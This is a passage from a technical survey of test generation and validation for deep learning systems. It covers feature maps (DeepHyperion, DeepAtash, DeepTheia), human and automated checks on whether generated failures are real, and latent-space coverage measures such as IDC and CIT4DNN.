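|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| | DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| | DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| | DLFuzz | 111 |
| | DeepJanus | 43 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion, five pairs of features | 140 to 213 |
| | DeepJanus | 5 |

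These comparisons favour DeepHyperion because a tool scores higher on both the number of failing cells and their sparseness by filling the map, which DeepHyperion is designed to do. DeepJanus is designed to keep only a few well-separated pairs. The totals also seem to count different things. A map of 25 by 25 cells holds at most 625 digits, so DeepHyperion's 7,292 must include many that it later discarded, while DeepJanus's 43 seems to count only the digits in its final archive.

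Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024), reports a fairer comparison that also counts the inputs DeepJanus and DLFuzz generated and then discarded. On digits, DeepHyperion still found failures in significantly more cells. On roads, DeepJanus did about as well as an improved version of DeepHyperion on two of the three maps, including the one with the two behavioural features. Much of DeepHyperion's original advantage on roads probably came from ignoring the inputs DeepJanus had discarded, although the driving network was also retrained between the two comparisons, which may explain part of the change.

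### How likely is a failure in each cell?

Zohdinasab and colleagues estimated each cell's failure probability as the share of inputs generated for it that failed, because a single failure does not show that the cell's combination of features is dangerous. They highlighted a cell if this probability exceeded 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeded 0.65. With the usual 95% interval, the lower end is about 0.60 for 9 failures out of 10 inputs, which would not be enough, and about 0.70 for 18 out of 20, which would.

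The digit maps had several regions where the classifier was likely to fail. It was very likely to fail on thin 5s that leaned to the left or had broken strokes. It also failed on bold 5s when part of the figure closed into a circle, but Zohdinasab and colleagues remark that these could be considered 6s or 9s, so the classifier may be labelling them correctly. The 2021 method gives all of a digit's descendants the expected label 5, with no limit on how far they may differ from the original, and no independent judges looked at the digits.

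On the driving maps, failures were likely where the car drove near the edge of its lane and either changed its steering often or the road had a very sharp turn. The map of two purely structural features, the number of turns and the tightest radius, had no region where failures were likely. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may be more useful for describing the conditions that cause failures. However, failure means leaving the lane, so a car that drives near the edge is already close to failing. A developer learns more from a link between failures and the shape of the road.

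The percentages describe inputs that the search generated, not digits that people write. The confidence interval treats each input as independent, but many inputs in a cell may descend from one awkward parent and fail for the same reason. The thesis also shows that a cell's features do not determine the outcome. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the improved search found failures in an average of 61 cells where the classifier had handled every training image correctly. It found failures in another 101 cells that contained no training images. The failing digits in the 61 cells must have differed from the training images there in some way that boldness and discontinuity do not measure.

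Zohdinasab also compared feature maps with two methods that highlight the pixels or words behind a prediction. Feature maps and the highlighting methods grouped the same failures differently. In 28% of cases across 48 questionnaires, software engineering experts found none of the explanations useful. The explanations did worse for images than for text.

### Favouring productive parents

The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, changes how the search picks a parent. Each input x on the map has a contribution score,

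$$CS(x)=\frac{\text{times a mutated copy of }x\text{ earned a place on the map}}{\text{times the search selected }x}.$$

The score starts at 1, so untried inputs get an early chance. If the first copy earns a place and the second does not, the score falls to 0.5. The program still picks a parent at random half the time, and otherwise favours those with high scores.

The scores significantly raised the number of failing cells on five of the six maps. On the map of rotation and discontinuity, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in over 120 more cells than DeepHyperion and filled almost twice as many cells overall. Many of the additional failures were in a large region of tilted digits that DeepHyperion had left empty, so an empty region on its map did not mean that such digits were impossible.

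DeepHyperion-CS also rejects any digit whose pixel distance from its original seed is 2 or more, which makes a change of class less likely but still possible.

### DeepAtash: tests for one cell

Sometimes a developer already knows which features matter. For example, after release, a digit reader may start receiving many thin, tilted digits that were rare in its training data. *DeepAtash Focused Test Generation for Deep Learning Systems* (2023) addresses this shift. The developer chooses a target cell, and DeepAtash looks for varied failures inside it.

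The search tries to reduce the distance to the target cell, lower the classifier's margin and stay far from the solutions already in the archive. Zohdinasab tried measuring distance from the archived solutions between raw inputs, between heatmaps of the pixels or words that influenced the prediction, and between latent vectors, which for digits came from a VAE. The best version used latent distance and NSGA-II, the same multi-objective algorithm as DeepJanus. The program uses latent space only to measure variety, and still changes a digit by moving the points on its curves.

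The second task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. DeepAtash changed a review by replacing words with synonyms, adding a synonym after an adjective or repeating a sentence.

Zohdinasab chose 18 target cells from DeepHyperion-CS's maps, some with a high failure probability, some with a lower one and six that were empty. In an hour, DeepAtash put an average of 16.0 failing digits in the target cell, compared with 1.4 for DeepHyperion-CS. For reviews, the averages were 19.5 and 1.7. DeepHyperion-CS did better on only one target, with 2.4 digits to DeepAtash's 1.2. DeepAtash should do better overall because it aims at one cell while DeepHyperion-CS spreads its effort over the whole map, so the results for the empty cells are more informative. DeepAtash produced failures in all six, and DeepHyperion-CS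 reached none of them.

Targeting a particular cell is harder when every test requires a simulated drive. On three road targets, DeepAtash found no failures in or next to the target cell in ten hours. DeepAtash-LR starts by running real simulations, then fits linear regressions that predict the car's behaviour from the shape of the road. It uses these predictions to discard unpromising roads, but still simulates each road before adding it to the archive. DeepAtash-LR produced failures in seven of eight target cells, averaging 3.8 per run, compared with fewer than 0.1 for DeepHyperion-CS.

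### Retraining on the targeted failures

Zohdinasab added some of the targeted failures to the original training data, trained each network for a few more epochs (passes through the data), and tested it on the remaining failures. The ranges cover three pairs of features for each system.

| System and measure | Usual test set, before | Usual test set, after | Targeted tests, before | Targeted tests, after |
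|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, accuracy | 99.11% | 99.23% to 99.24% | 0% | 99.02% to 99.92% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 88.19% | 89.56% to 89.58% | 0% | 97.35% to 99.47% |
| Driving network, roads completed | 100% | 93% to 100% | 0% | 57% to 75% |

Accuracy on the targeted tests starts at 0% because DeepAtash keeps only failures. The rise to almost 100% probably overstates what the classifiers learned. The new training and test inputs come from the same searches around the same cells, so many are likely to be very similar. All the inputs for a task also have the same expected label, "5" for the digits and "positive" for the reviews. A network could do well by learning to give that label to anything unusual in the target region.

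The small gains on the usual test sets show that the classifiers did not lose accuracy elsewhere. Zohdinasab suggests that the new inputs helped the networks generalise. The extra epochs could have had the same effect, and the thesis does not report results for a network given the extra training without the new inputs.

The driving result is less striking but easier to trust, because the test roads have no labels that could be wrong. The retrained network completed 63% of the targeted roads on average. The usual test set for driving contained only ten random roads, so the drop to 93% for one pair of features could be due to chance.

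### DeepTheia: features without human raters

The methods described so far depend on people who can name the relevant features and on a hand-built model of the input. Neither is available for photographs of pizzas, so DeepTheia, the last tool in the thesis, replaces both with neural networks.

DeepTheia gets its features by running an image through either the network under test or VGG16, a standard image classifier, and recording the outputs of a late layer. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which these outputs vary most across images of the class, and an image's position along them determines its cell. DeepTheia mutates a photograph by giving it to Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, with a prompt such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed". Zohdinasab first trained the model further on ImageNet pictures of the class. DeepTheia still mutates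 digits by changing their curves, so the digit experiments compare only the features.

A useful map should separate failures from correct answers. Zohdinasab measured this with the impurity of each cell,

$$1-(p_{\text{fail}}^2+p_{\text{correct}}^2),$$

where the two values of p are the shares of failing and correctly handled inputs. A cell with one outcome has an impurity of 0, an even mixture has 0.5, and a cell with nine failures and one correct answer has 0.18.

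| System | Source of the features | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | People: rotation and boldness | 289 | 0.031 |
| | People: discontinuity and boldness | 269 | 0.070 |
| | People: rotation and discontinuity | 279 | 0.083 |
| | Network under test | 263 | 0.028 |
| | VGG16 | 346 | 0.052 |
| Pizza photographs | Network under test (ResNet-50) | 146 | 0.021 |
| | VGG16 | 185 | 0.011 |
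| Teddy bear photographs | Network under test (ResNet-50) | 164 | 0.061 |
| | VGG16 | 159 | 0.047 |

The automatic features did about as well on digits as those people chose. The low figure for the network under test is unsurprising, because the classifier computes its answer from the same late-layer outputs that define the map. VGG16 gives a more independent result, and its impurity lies between those of the best and second-best pairs of human-chosen features.

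Impurity can also be low when the map does not separate failures from correct answers at all. If 1% of the images in every cell failed, for example, the average impurity would be only about 0.02. The thesis does not give the overall failure rate for the photographs, so it is hard to tell how far the features explain the impurity of 0.011 for pizzas. About 40% of the filled cells also contained only one image, so their impurity was automatically 0.

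The new axes have no names, so a developer can see that a group of pizzas fails but must work out what they share. To check whether such groups make sense to people, Zohdinasab showed crowd workers four images from one cell beside four from different cells, and asked which set was more alike. On both digits and photographs, workers chose the single cell in 78.25% of their answers. This suggests that the cells hold similar images, but those images may differ from the rest in many ways, and the study did not ask people to identify the cause of a failure.

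The study also did not check whether the altered photographs still showed pizzas or teddy bears. Zohdinasab relies on the prompt to preserve the label, but the search does not check that the diffusion model has drawn what the prompt describes, so some of the counted failures may be correct answers.

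## 2021 to 2023: how many generated failures are real

Like DeepTheia, most earlier testing tools did not check whether the labels of their images were correct. In 2021, software testing researchers began to check images from several tools at once, first with a generative model and then by asking people.

### Invalid tests and inflated coverage

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) starts from the observation that an ordinary program handles invalid input in separate code, whereas in a neural network an invalid image activates many of the same neurons as a valid one.

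To decide which tests were valid, Dola and colleagues trained a VAE on the same images as the network under test. Its decoder returns a mean μ̂ and a spread σ̂ for each pixel instead of a single brightness. If each pixel follows a normal distribution, the log-probability of the original image x is

$$\log p(x)=-\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}+\log\hat\sigma_i\right]+\text{constant}.$$

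This value is high when the reconstruction is close to the original and the decoder's spread is small. Riccio and Tonella call the value reconstruction fidelity and the whole method Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV).

DAIV rejects images whose fidelity falls below a threshold, and it needs a set of outliers to choose that threshold. The outliers should have the same size as the valid images but show something else. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as outliers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

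$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where P is the share of accepted images that are valid and R is the share of valid images that the threshold accepts. The best thresholds scored 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. These scores show that the VAE can tell digits from clothing, which is easier than telling a readable digit from an unreadable one.

Dola and colleagues then ran three tools on four MNIST classifiers and four SVHN classifiers. Besides DeepXplore and DLFuzz, they used DeepConcolic, which runs a network on real inputs and solves constraints to find inputs that activate further neurons. The VAE rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely:

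- It rejected every test from DeepConcolic.
- On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests when the tool covered part of the digit with a rectangle, and fewer than 1% when the tool scattered small patches.
- It rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three of the MNIST classifiers, fewer than 1% for the fourth, and 9% to 20% for the SVHN classifiers.

The invalid tests often raised coverage. On LeNet-1, DeepXplore's valid tests activated 38.5% of the neurons and its invalid tests 55.8%. Together they also activated 55.8%, so the valid tests activated no neurons that the invalid ones had missed. Across all the networks, tools and four measures of coverage, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the cases involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Even so, choosing tests by coverage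 may favour invalid images.

### Adding a VAE's density to the search

Dola and colleagues also put the VAE inside DeepXplore's search. At each step the search follows the gradient of

$$\text{DeepXplore's objective}+\lambda\,p(x\mid\hat\mu,\hat\sigma),$$

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The search still changes pixels, and the VAE only pulls the image towards regions where training images are common. The program keeps a test if it exposes a disagreement between the networks and its fidelity is above the threshold.

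Starting from 200 seeds per network, the combined search found 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. On LeNet-1, for example, it found 29 valid tests, while DeepXplore found one. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

The same VAE guided the search and checked the results, so these gains show only that the search can find images the VAE accepts. People might not find more of the images readable. To see how much the results depended on the model, Dola and colleagues repeated the validity check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that assigns an image a probability one pixel at a time. On MNIST, PixelCNN++ was trained on the same digits as the VAE but rejected every DLFuzz test, including those for the classifier on which the VAE had rejected fewer than 1%.

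### SelfOracle's false-alarm rate

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV with another validator based on a VAE, SelfOracle, which was originally an anomaly detector for self-driving cars. SelfOracle doesn't need outliers. It measures the reconstruction error of each training image and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, to these errors. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and the threshold θ is the error that satisfies

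$$\int_\theta^\infty g(e)\,de=\alpha,$$

where g is the fitted curve. SelfOracle rejects any image whose error exceeds θ. Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so if the curve fits well, SelfOracle should reject about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

Neither validator looks at the expected label. A clear 6 made from a 5 should pass both.

### Asking 220 people

To study how people judged the images, Riccio and Tonella used each of five tools to generate 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. For ImageNet, they generated 20 with each tool except DeepJanus. The expected label was "5" for every digit image and "pizza" for every ImageNet image.

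Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them assessed each image. For digits, the choices were 0 to 9 or no digit. For ImageNet, the choices were the expected class, the class the network had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Each survey included an image with an obvious answer, and they discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

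Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both assessors gave it a class, counted it as invalid if neither did, and left it out if only one did. In the table below, the human validity rate is therefore a share of the images on which the two assessors agreed, and the label preservation rate is a share of the valid images. The last column combines these rates into the number of true failures that the assessors confirmed.

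| Dataset | Tool | DAIV: valid | SelfOracle: valid | Assessors agreed | People: valid | Label preserved | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| | Feature perturbation | 90% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
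| | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| | Feature perturbation | 99% | 100% | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
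| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| | Feature perturbation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

Some of the validators' percentages conflict with the paper's more detailed counts. The largest conflict is in SelfOracle's result for DLFuzz's digits, where the table gives 85% but the counts imply at least 99%.

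On MNIST, assessors judged almost every image from the two latent methods valid, but only 54% to 58% of those valid images still showed a 5. The problem was worse on SVHN, where assessors confirmed 114 of 500 misclassified house numbers as true failures across all five tools.

### From 100 misclassified house numbers to six failures

SINVAD's SVHN result shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

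1. SINVAD produced 100 images that were meant to show a 5, and the network gave every one of them another label.
2. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 of the 100. The other 26 dropped out.
3. Of those 74, they considered 67 to be house numbers, which gives the validity rate of 90%.
4. Of those 67, six still showed a 5, which gives the label preservation rate of 9%.

Counting misbehaviours would give 100 failures, and a perfect validity filter would reduce that to 67. Only six are confirmed true failures. The total would rise to 32 if all 26 omitted images were also true failures, but this is unlikely because one of the two assessors said of each image that it did not show a house number.

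The remaining 61 valid images showed a digit other than 5. The network may have labelled many of them correctly, but the label preservation rate does not show how many, because it compares people's answers only with the expected label.

### Why the results differ between tools

Nearly all the inputs DLFuzz generated on MNIST kept their seed's label because DLFuzz changes the seed very little. DeepXplore changes it more, and its lighting operation turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance from the seed, since changes can accumulate when only the size of each step is limited.

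DLFuzz's low rate of 50% on SVHN is harder to explain, because its changes there were also slight. SVHN images can be hard to read, so people might have misread some of the seeds even without the changes. The study did not measure how often people could read the unaltered seeds.

SINVAD's latent space does not separate changes of style from changes of digit, so a search that moves away from "5" can succeed by generating a convincing 1, as in one of the published SVHN examples. Riccio and Tonella also point out that feature perturbation keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, while SINVAD does not. This may explain why feature perturbation preserved labels more often than SINVAD on SVHN, although it did so slightly less often on MNIST.

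For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella replaced SINVAD's VAE with BigGAN, the GAN that feature perturbation also uses. Without limits on its internal values, BigGAN produced some patchworks of unrelated parts. People agreed on only ten of the 20 images from this version of SINVAD and accepted six of those. With feature perturbation, people recognised a pizza in all 20. This result is better than Dunn and colleagues' study had suggested, where judges rejected 28% of BigGAN's unaltered images. However, those images covered many classes, and pizzas may be easier than most for BigGAN to generate.

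DeepJanus's curve model suits the pen strokes of MNIST, but on SVHN it turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines. The VAEs, which were trained on colour photographs, rejected all or nearly all of these outlines, but people could still see a digit in 61% of the outlines they agreed on. The digit they saw was seldom a 5, perhaps because tracing a photograph also turns shadows and parts of neighbouring digits into strokes.

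### What the two validators rejected

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators matched human judgement with an average accuracy of 78%, which they call a good match. But a program that accepted every image would have scored higher, because most of the images were valid. The following totals combine their counts for all 914 images on which people agreed.

| Validator | Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected | Agreement with people |
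|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 of 819 | 40 of 95 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 712 of 819 | 29 of 95 | 81% |
| Accepting every image | 819 of 819 | 0 of 95 | 90% |

People agreed with only 21% of SelfOracle's rejections. All 29 correct rejections were house-number images generated by DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected all but one of the DeepJanus images on which people agreed with each other, whether or not they found the image readable. On MNIST, neither validator rejected any of the 19 images that people found invalid, 18 of which DeepXplore had generated. A VAE trained on digits with black backgrounds can probably reconstruct an almost black image very well, even when no digit is readable.

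The validators also rejected some valid digits because of faint noise. MNIST backgrounds are perfectly black, so a grey speckle that people ignore is unlike anything in the training data. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's digits that both assessors could read.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including SINVAD's patchworks. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on many varied photographs learns edges and textures from which it can rebuild almost anything. DAIV's outliers, photographs of celebrities, also shared many of these features with ImageNet, so no threshold could separate the two sets well. In general, these validators measure whether an image's local details resemble the training data, while people judge the image by what it shows.

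### How far the percentages can be trusted

The samples are small. SINVAD preserved the label in six of 67 SVHN images, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 4% to 18%, so it is safe to conclude that most labels changed. The ImageNet figures are much less certain. SINVAD's 60% validity rate comes from ten images and has an interval of about 31% to 83%. Riccio and Tonella found no significant differences in label preservation between the tools on this dataset.

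The published validity rates for SVHN may be too high because they leave out the 134 of 500 images on which the assessors disagreed, and these are probably harder to read than the rest. The ImageNet surveys offered "pizza" as one of only four answers, so someone shown an odd round object might choose it even if they would not have thought of pizza unprompted.

All the digits were meant to be 5s, and other digits might change class less easily. The study also used one classifier per dataset and adapted several tools to datasets their developers had not used. Its results apply to these versions of the tools and may not hold for VAEs, GANs or curve models in general.

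### Requesting a class instead of inheriting one

Images from Song and colleagues' 2018 attack showed the intended digit far more often than SINVAD's did. Crowd workers saw the requested digit in about 85% of the attack's misclassified MNIST images and in 84% to 92% of its SVHN images. The corresponding figures for SINVAD are 56 and six images out of 100. Song and colleagues' generator takes the class as a separate input, whereas SINVAD's latent vector has to encode both the digit and how it is written.

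This is a likely cause of the gap, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Song and colleagues used a different type of generator, penalised large moves in latent space and, on SVHN, also rewarded images that a second classifier labelled as the requested digit. They covered all ten digits and labelled each image by a majority of five votes. The classifiers they attacked had been trained to resist attacks, but this probably does not explain the gap, since Dunn and colleagues found that their attack preserved the intended label more often against an undefended classifier than against a certified one.

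Some later generators that start from a labelled image also keep nearly all the labels correct. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters labelled images with a diffusion model and a large language model, and human evaluators found that only one of 300 classification images no longer matched its label. These 300 were a random sample of all the altered images, including those the classifier got right. Images that have changed class are more likely to appear as failures, so the share of wrong labels among apparent failures could be higher. For driving scenes, evaluators reached a consensus on 13 cases and confirmed that pedestrians were still present in 11 of them (84.6%).

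### Validators that learn from people

Because reconstruction error was a weak test of validity, researchers began training validators on human judgements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes HiL-TV, which compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including pixel differences, texture similarity and the reconstruction error of a VAE. A random forest or similar classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of measures indicate a valid change.

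HiL-TV asks a person only about uncertain cases:

1. Train the classifier on a small set of image pairs that people have labelled.
2. Accept its verdict on every remaining pair for which its confidence exceeds a threshold.
3. Ask a person to label a few of the pairs that are left.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels and return to step 2.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on 6,493 photographs of power equipment with artificial fog, rain or snow, and on 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 97% accuracy and clearly outperformed a validator that used only a VAE and the same amount of manual labelling. The VAE's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with validity (0.02 on the power equipment images and −0.09 on CIFAR-10). Ghobari and colleagues suspect they would have needed to redesign the VAE for each dataset.

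How much labour HiL-TV saved depended on the images. To reach 96% accuracy, people had to label 19.5% of the power-equipment images but 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The 96% includes the images that people labelled, which count as correct. On the CIFAR-10 images that people did not label, HiL-TV's accuracy was about 92%, and accepting every image would have given 81%. HiL-TV needs an original image for comparison, so it cannot be used on images generated from scratch.

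In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator whose only input is the generated image. They started from VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, and trained its final layers to predict the human verdicts that Riccio and Tonella had collected. For ImageNet, they generated 480 new images and recruited 96 more assessors, using a labelling procedure from their earlier comparison of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models.

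They also tested three multimodal language models and DeepSVDD, which rejects images whose features lie too far from those of the training images. Each language model received an image and a definition of validity, but no labelled examples. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people on images that DeepNaqqal had not seen in training. The last row comes from the 2022 counts for the same digits.

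| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | – |

DeepNaqqal is the only validator here that beats accepting every digit, but its advantage nearly disappears with unfamiliar tools. When Maryam and colleagues trained it on all the tools but one and tested it on the one left out, its average agreement was 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, almost the same as for accepting every digit.

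The language models could reason about what an image shows, but they were often too strict about its appearance. People had found all of DLFuzz's MNIST digits readable, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them on only 26.3%. Newer models may do better.

Even a validator with a perfect score in this table would miss most of SINVAD's false alarms, because it should accept a 5 that has become a clear 1. Detecting that change requires comparing the image with its expected label.

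### Asking a model whether the answer has changed

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) makes that comparison with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text as input. The paper tests other vision-language models on tasks such as answering questions about photographs. The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, first receives the original image and text, the correct answer and the altered version, and classifies whether the answer still holds, has changed, or no longer makes sense. It receives the tested model's output only afterwards, in a separate call that checks whether the output is wrong, so the output cannot influence the expected answer.

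For six tested models, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. It found that the correct answer had changed in 14.8% of cases, and it marked another 2.1% as invalid or undecided. In the remaining 1.4%, the tested model had given a correct answer in different words, such as a synonym.

Duan and colleagues had graduate students check samples of these verdicts without knowing what the judge had decided. The students agreed with 85.0% to 93.9% of the confirmed failures, depending on the method and task, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections. For a version of SINVAD adapted to this setting, they agreed with 85% to 90% of the confirmed failures, but that estimate comes from only about 20 images per task, and the confidence intervals extend down to 62%.

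These figures can't be compared directly with the accuracies for DeepNaqqal, because the judge had an easier task. It received the original and its answer, and a filter had already removed images that differed too much from their originals. A search that generates an image from scratch could give such a judge the requested class, but not an original.

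## 2022 to 2026: covering the latent space systematically

Even a tester who could recognise every true failure would need to know when to stop testing. A tester learns little about how a network handles bold, slanted digits from a thousand readable ones that are all thin and upright. Neuron coverage is a poor guide. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that raising it led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. DeepHyperion's maps show which kinds of input the tests have reached, but people have to choose the features to map. Two research groups instead divided a VAE's latent space into regions and counted how many the tests reach.

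### Covering pairs instead of every combination

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, divides each of d latent dimensions into k intervals and measures the share of the k<sup>d</sup> combinations that a test set reaches. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Nine dimensions with 20 intervals each give about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

Combinatorial interaction testing, an established technique for ordinary software, requires only every combination of t settings at a time. Suppose a latent space has three dimensions, each with a low and a high interval. Exhaustive testing takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every pair of settings:

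| Test | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | High | High | Low |

Any two columns contain all four pairs: low–low, low–high, high–low and high–high. The tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three settings are high. The larger example has 672,000 combinations of three intervals, and a single test covers 84 of them.

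### Input distribution coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, apply this idea to the latent space of a VAE. Their measure, IDC, works as follows:

1. Reject images that look unlike the training data, because invalid images can inflate coverage.
2. Encode each remaining image and keep the mean of every latent coordinate.
3. Ignore any dimension that the VAE hardly uses.
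4. Discard vectors that are unusually close to the origin or far from it.
5. Divide each dimension into intervals of equal probability and list the combinations of t intervals that the tests reach.
6. Divide the length of this list by the number of combinations that are possible.

In their worked example, the test set contains four images, and the VAE has five useful dimensions, each divided into four intervals. The filter rejects an entirely black image. The other three images reach 11 of the 20 intervals, so the coverage for t = 1 is 55%. Two more well-chosen images would reach the remaining nine.

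Dola and colleagues used dSprites, a dataset of simple images that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, to test whether IDC increases with variety. They compared adding images with a new feature value to adding many more images without one. For example, adding about 12,300 images of a new size raised the median coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while adding 221,212 images of the old sizes raised it only to 63.2%. New values raised coverage significantly more than extra images did for every feature except rotation. Dola and colleagues suggest that rotation was an exception because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

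The evidence that IDC predicts fault detection is weaker. Coverage correlated almost perfectly (0.99 to 1) with the number of misclassified images in a test set. But each test set contained all the images in the previous one, so neither number could fall. Any measure that grows with the size of the test set would show a similar correlation.

Coverage also depends on the VAE. Dola and colleagues tried CIFAR-10 VAEs with between 11 and 63 useful dimensions, and the same images produced different coverage percentages with different VAEs. A tester therefore cannot treat a figure such as 80% as a general standard. With one of the MNIST VAEs, even the standard test set of 10,000 digits covered 59% of the three-way combinations.

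### CIT4DNN and rare inputs

CIT4DNN generates a test set that reaches 100% coverage by construction. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a covering array, a table like the one above in which every combination of t intervals appears in at least one row. For each row, the program draws a latent vector from the listed intervals and decodes it into an image. The array does not depend on what the images show, so testers can reuse it with any VAE that has the same number of dimensions. Swapping its columns gives a new set of tests.

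The method finds rare inputs through the length of the latent vector,

$$\lVert z\rVert=\sqrt{z_1^2+\dots+z_k^2}.$$

If the coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, the vectors' lengths follow a chi distribution. Most vectors then lie in a shell around the origin, and the program can calculate the radii of a shell that contains, say, 99% of them. To generate rare inputs, it searches outside one shell but inside a slightly thicker one.

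In a two-dimensional example, the target lengths are between 2.90 and 3.26. If the vector drawn for a row is too short, a constraint solver finds another vector in the same intervals. The solver works with the squares of the coordinates, which makes the length constraint linear. The squares 0.04 and 9 give the vector (−0.2, 3), whose length is 3.01.

Dola and colleagues tested two networks on each of five datasets: MNIST, SVHN, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), TaxiNet (runway pictures for estimating an aircraft's heading) and Udacity (road pictures for choosing a steering angle). They counted a fault when the two classifiers chose different classes, or when the two predicted headings or steering angles had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the normal range. The ordinary inputs in the table come from the central 99% of the latent distribution, and the rare ones from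 between the 99.99% and 99.9999% shells.

| Dataset | Ordinary tests | Faults | Rare tests | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,658 | 768 (5.2%) | 16,073 | 3,145 (19.6%) |
| FashionMNIST | 17,777 | 4,341 (24.4%) | 18,366 | 4,953 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 29,702 | 5,537 (18.6%) | 29,717 | 7,320 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet | 13,504 | 1,739 (12.9%) | 15,446 | 2,626 (17.0%) |
| Udacity | 26,028 | 1,567 (6.0%) | 26,071 | 1,559 (6.0%) |

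Rare inputs caused more disagreements on every dataset except Udacity. But nobody labelled these images, so the number of true failures is unknown. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for the ordinary inputs. They expect images from far enough out in the latent space to stop resembling the training data, so some of the extra disagreements on MNIST may come from illegible images.

Random sampling seldom reached the rare region. On MNIST, it achieved only 88% coverage after an hour and 1.5 billion latent vectors, while CIT4DNN reached 100% in 74 seconds. For ordinary inputs, random sampling also achieved full coverage, but needed about seven times as many tests. The comparison favours CIT4DNN because that method directly targets the coverage measure, and it leaves out how many faults random sampling found.

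SINVAD found 842 faults with ordinary MNIST inputs in five hours, while one pass of CIT4DNN found 671. Drawing a second vector for each row raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339, in 50 seconds. CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many faults as SINVAD with rare inputs, but SINVAD cannot target them.

### Mixing an image with another class

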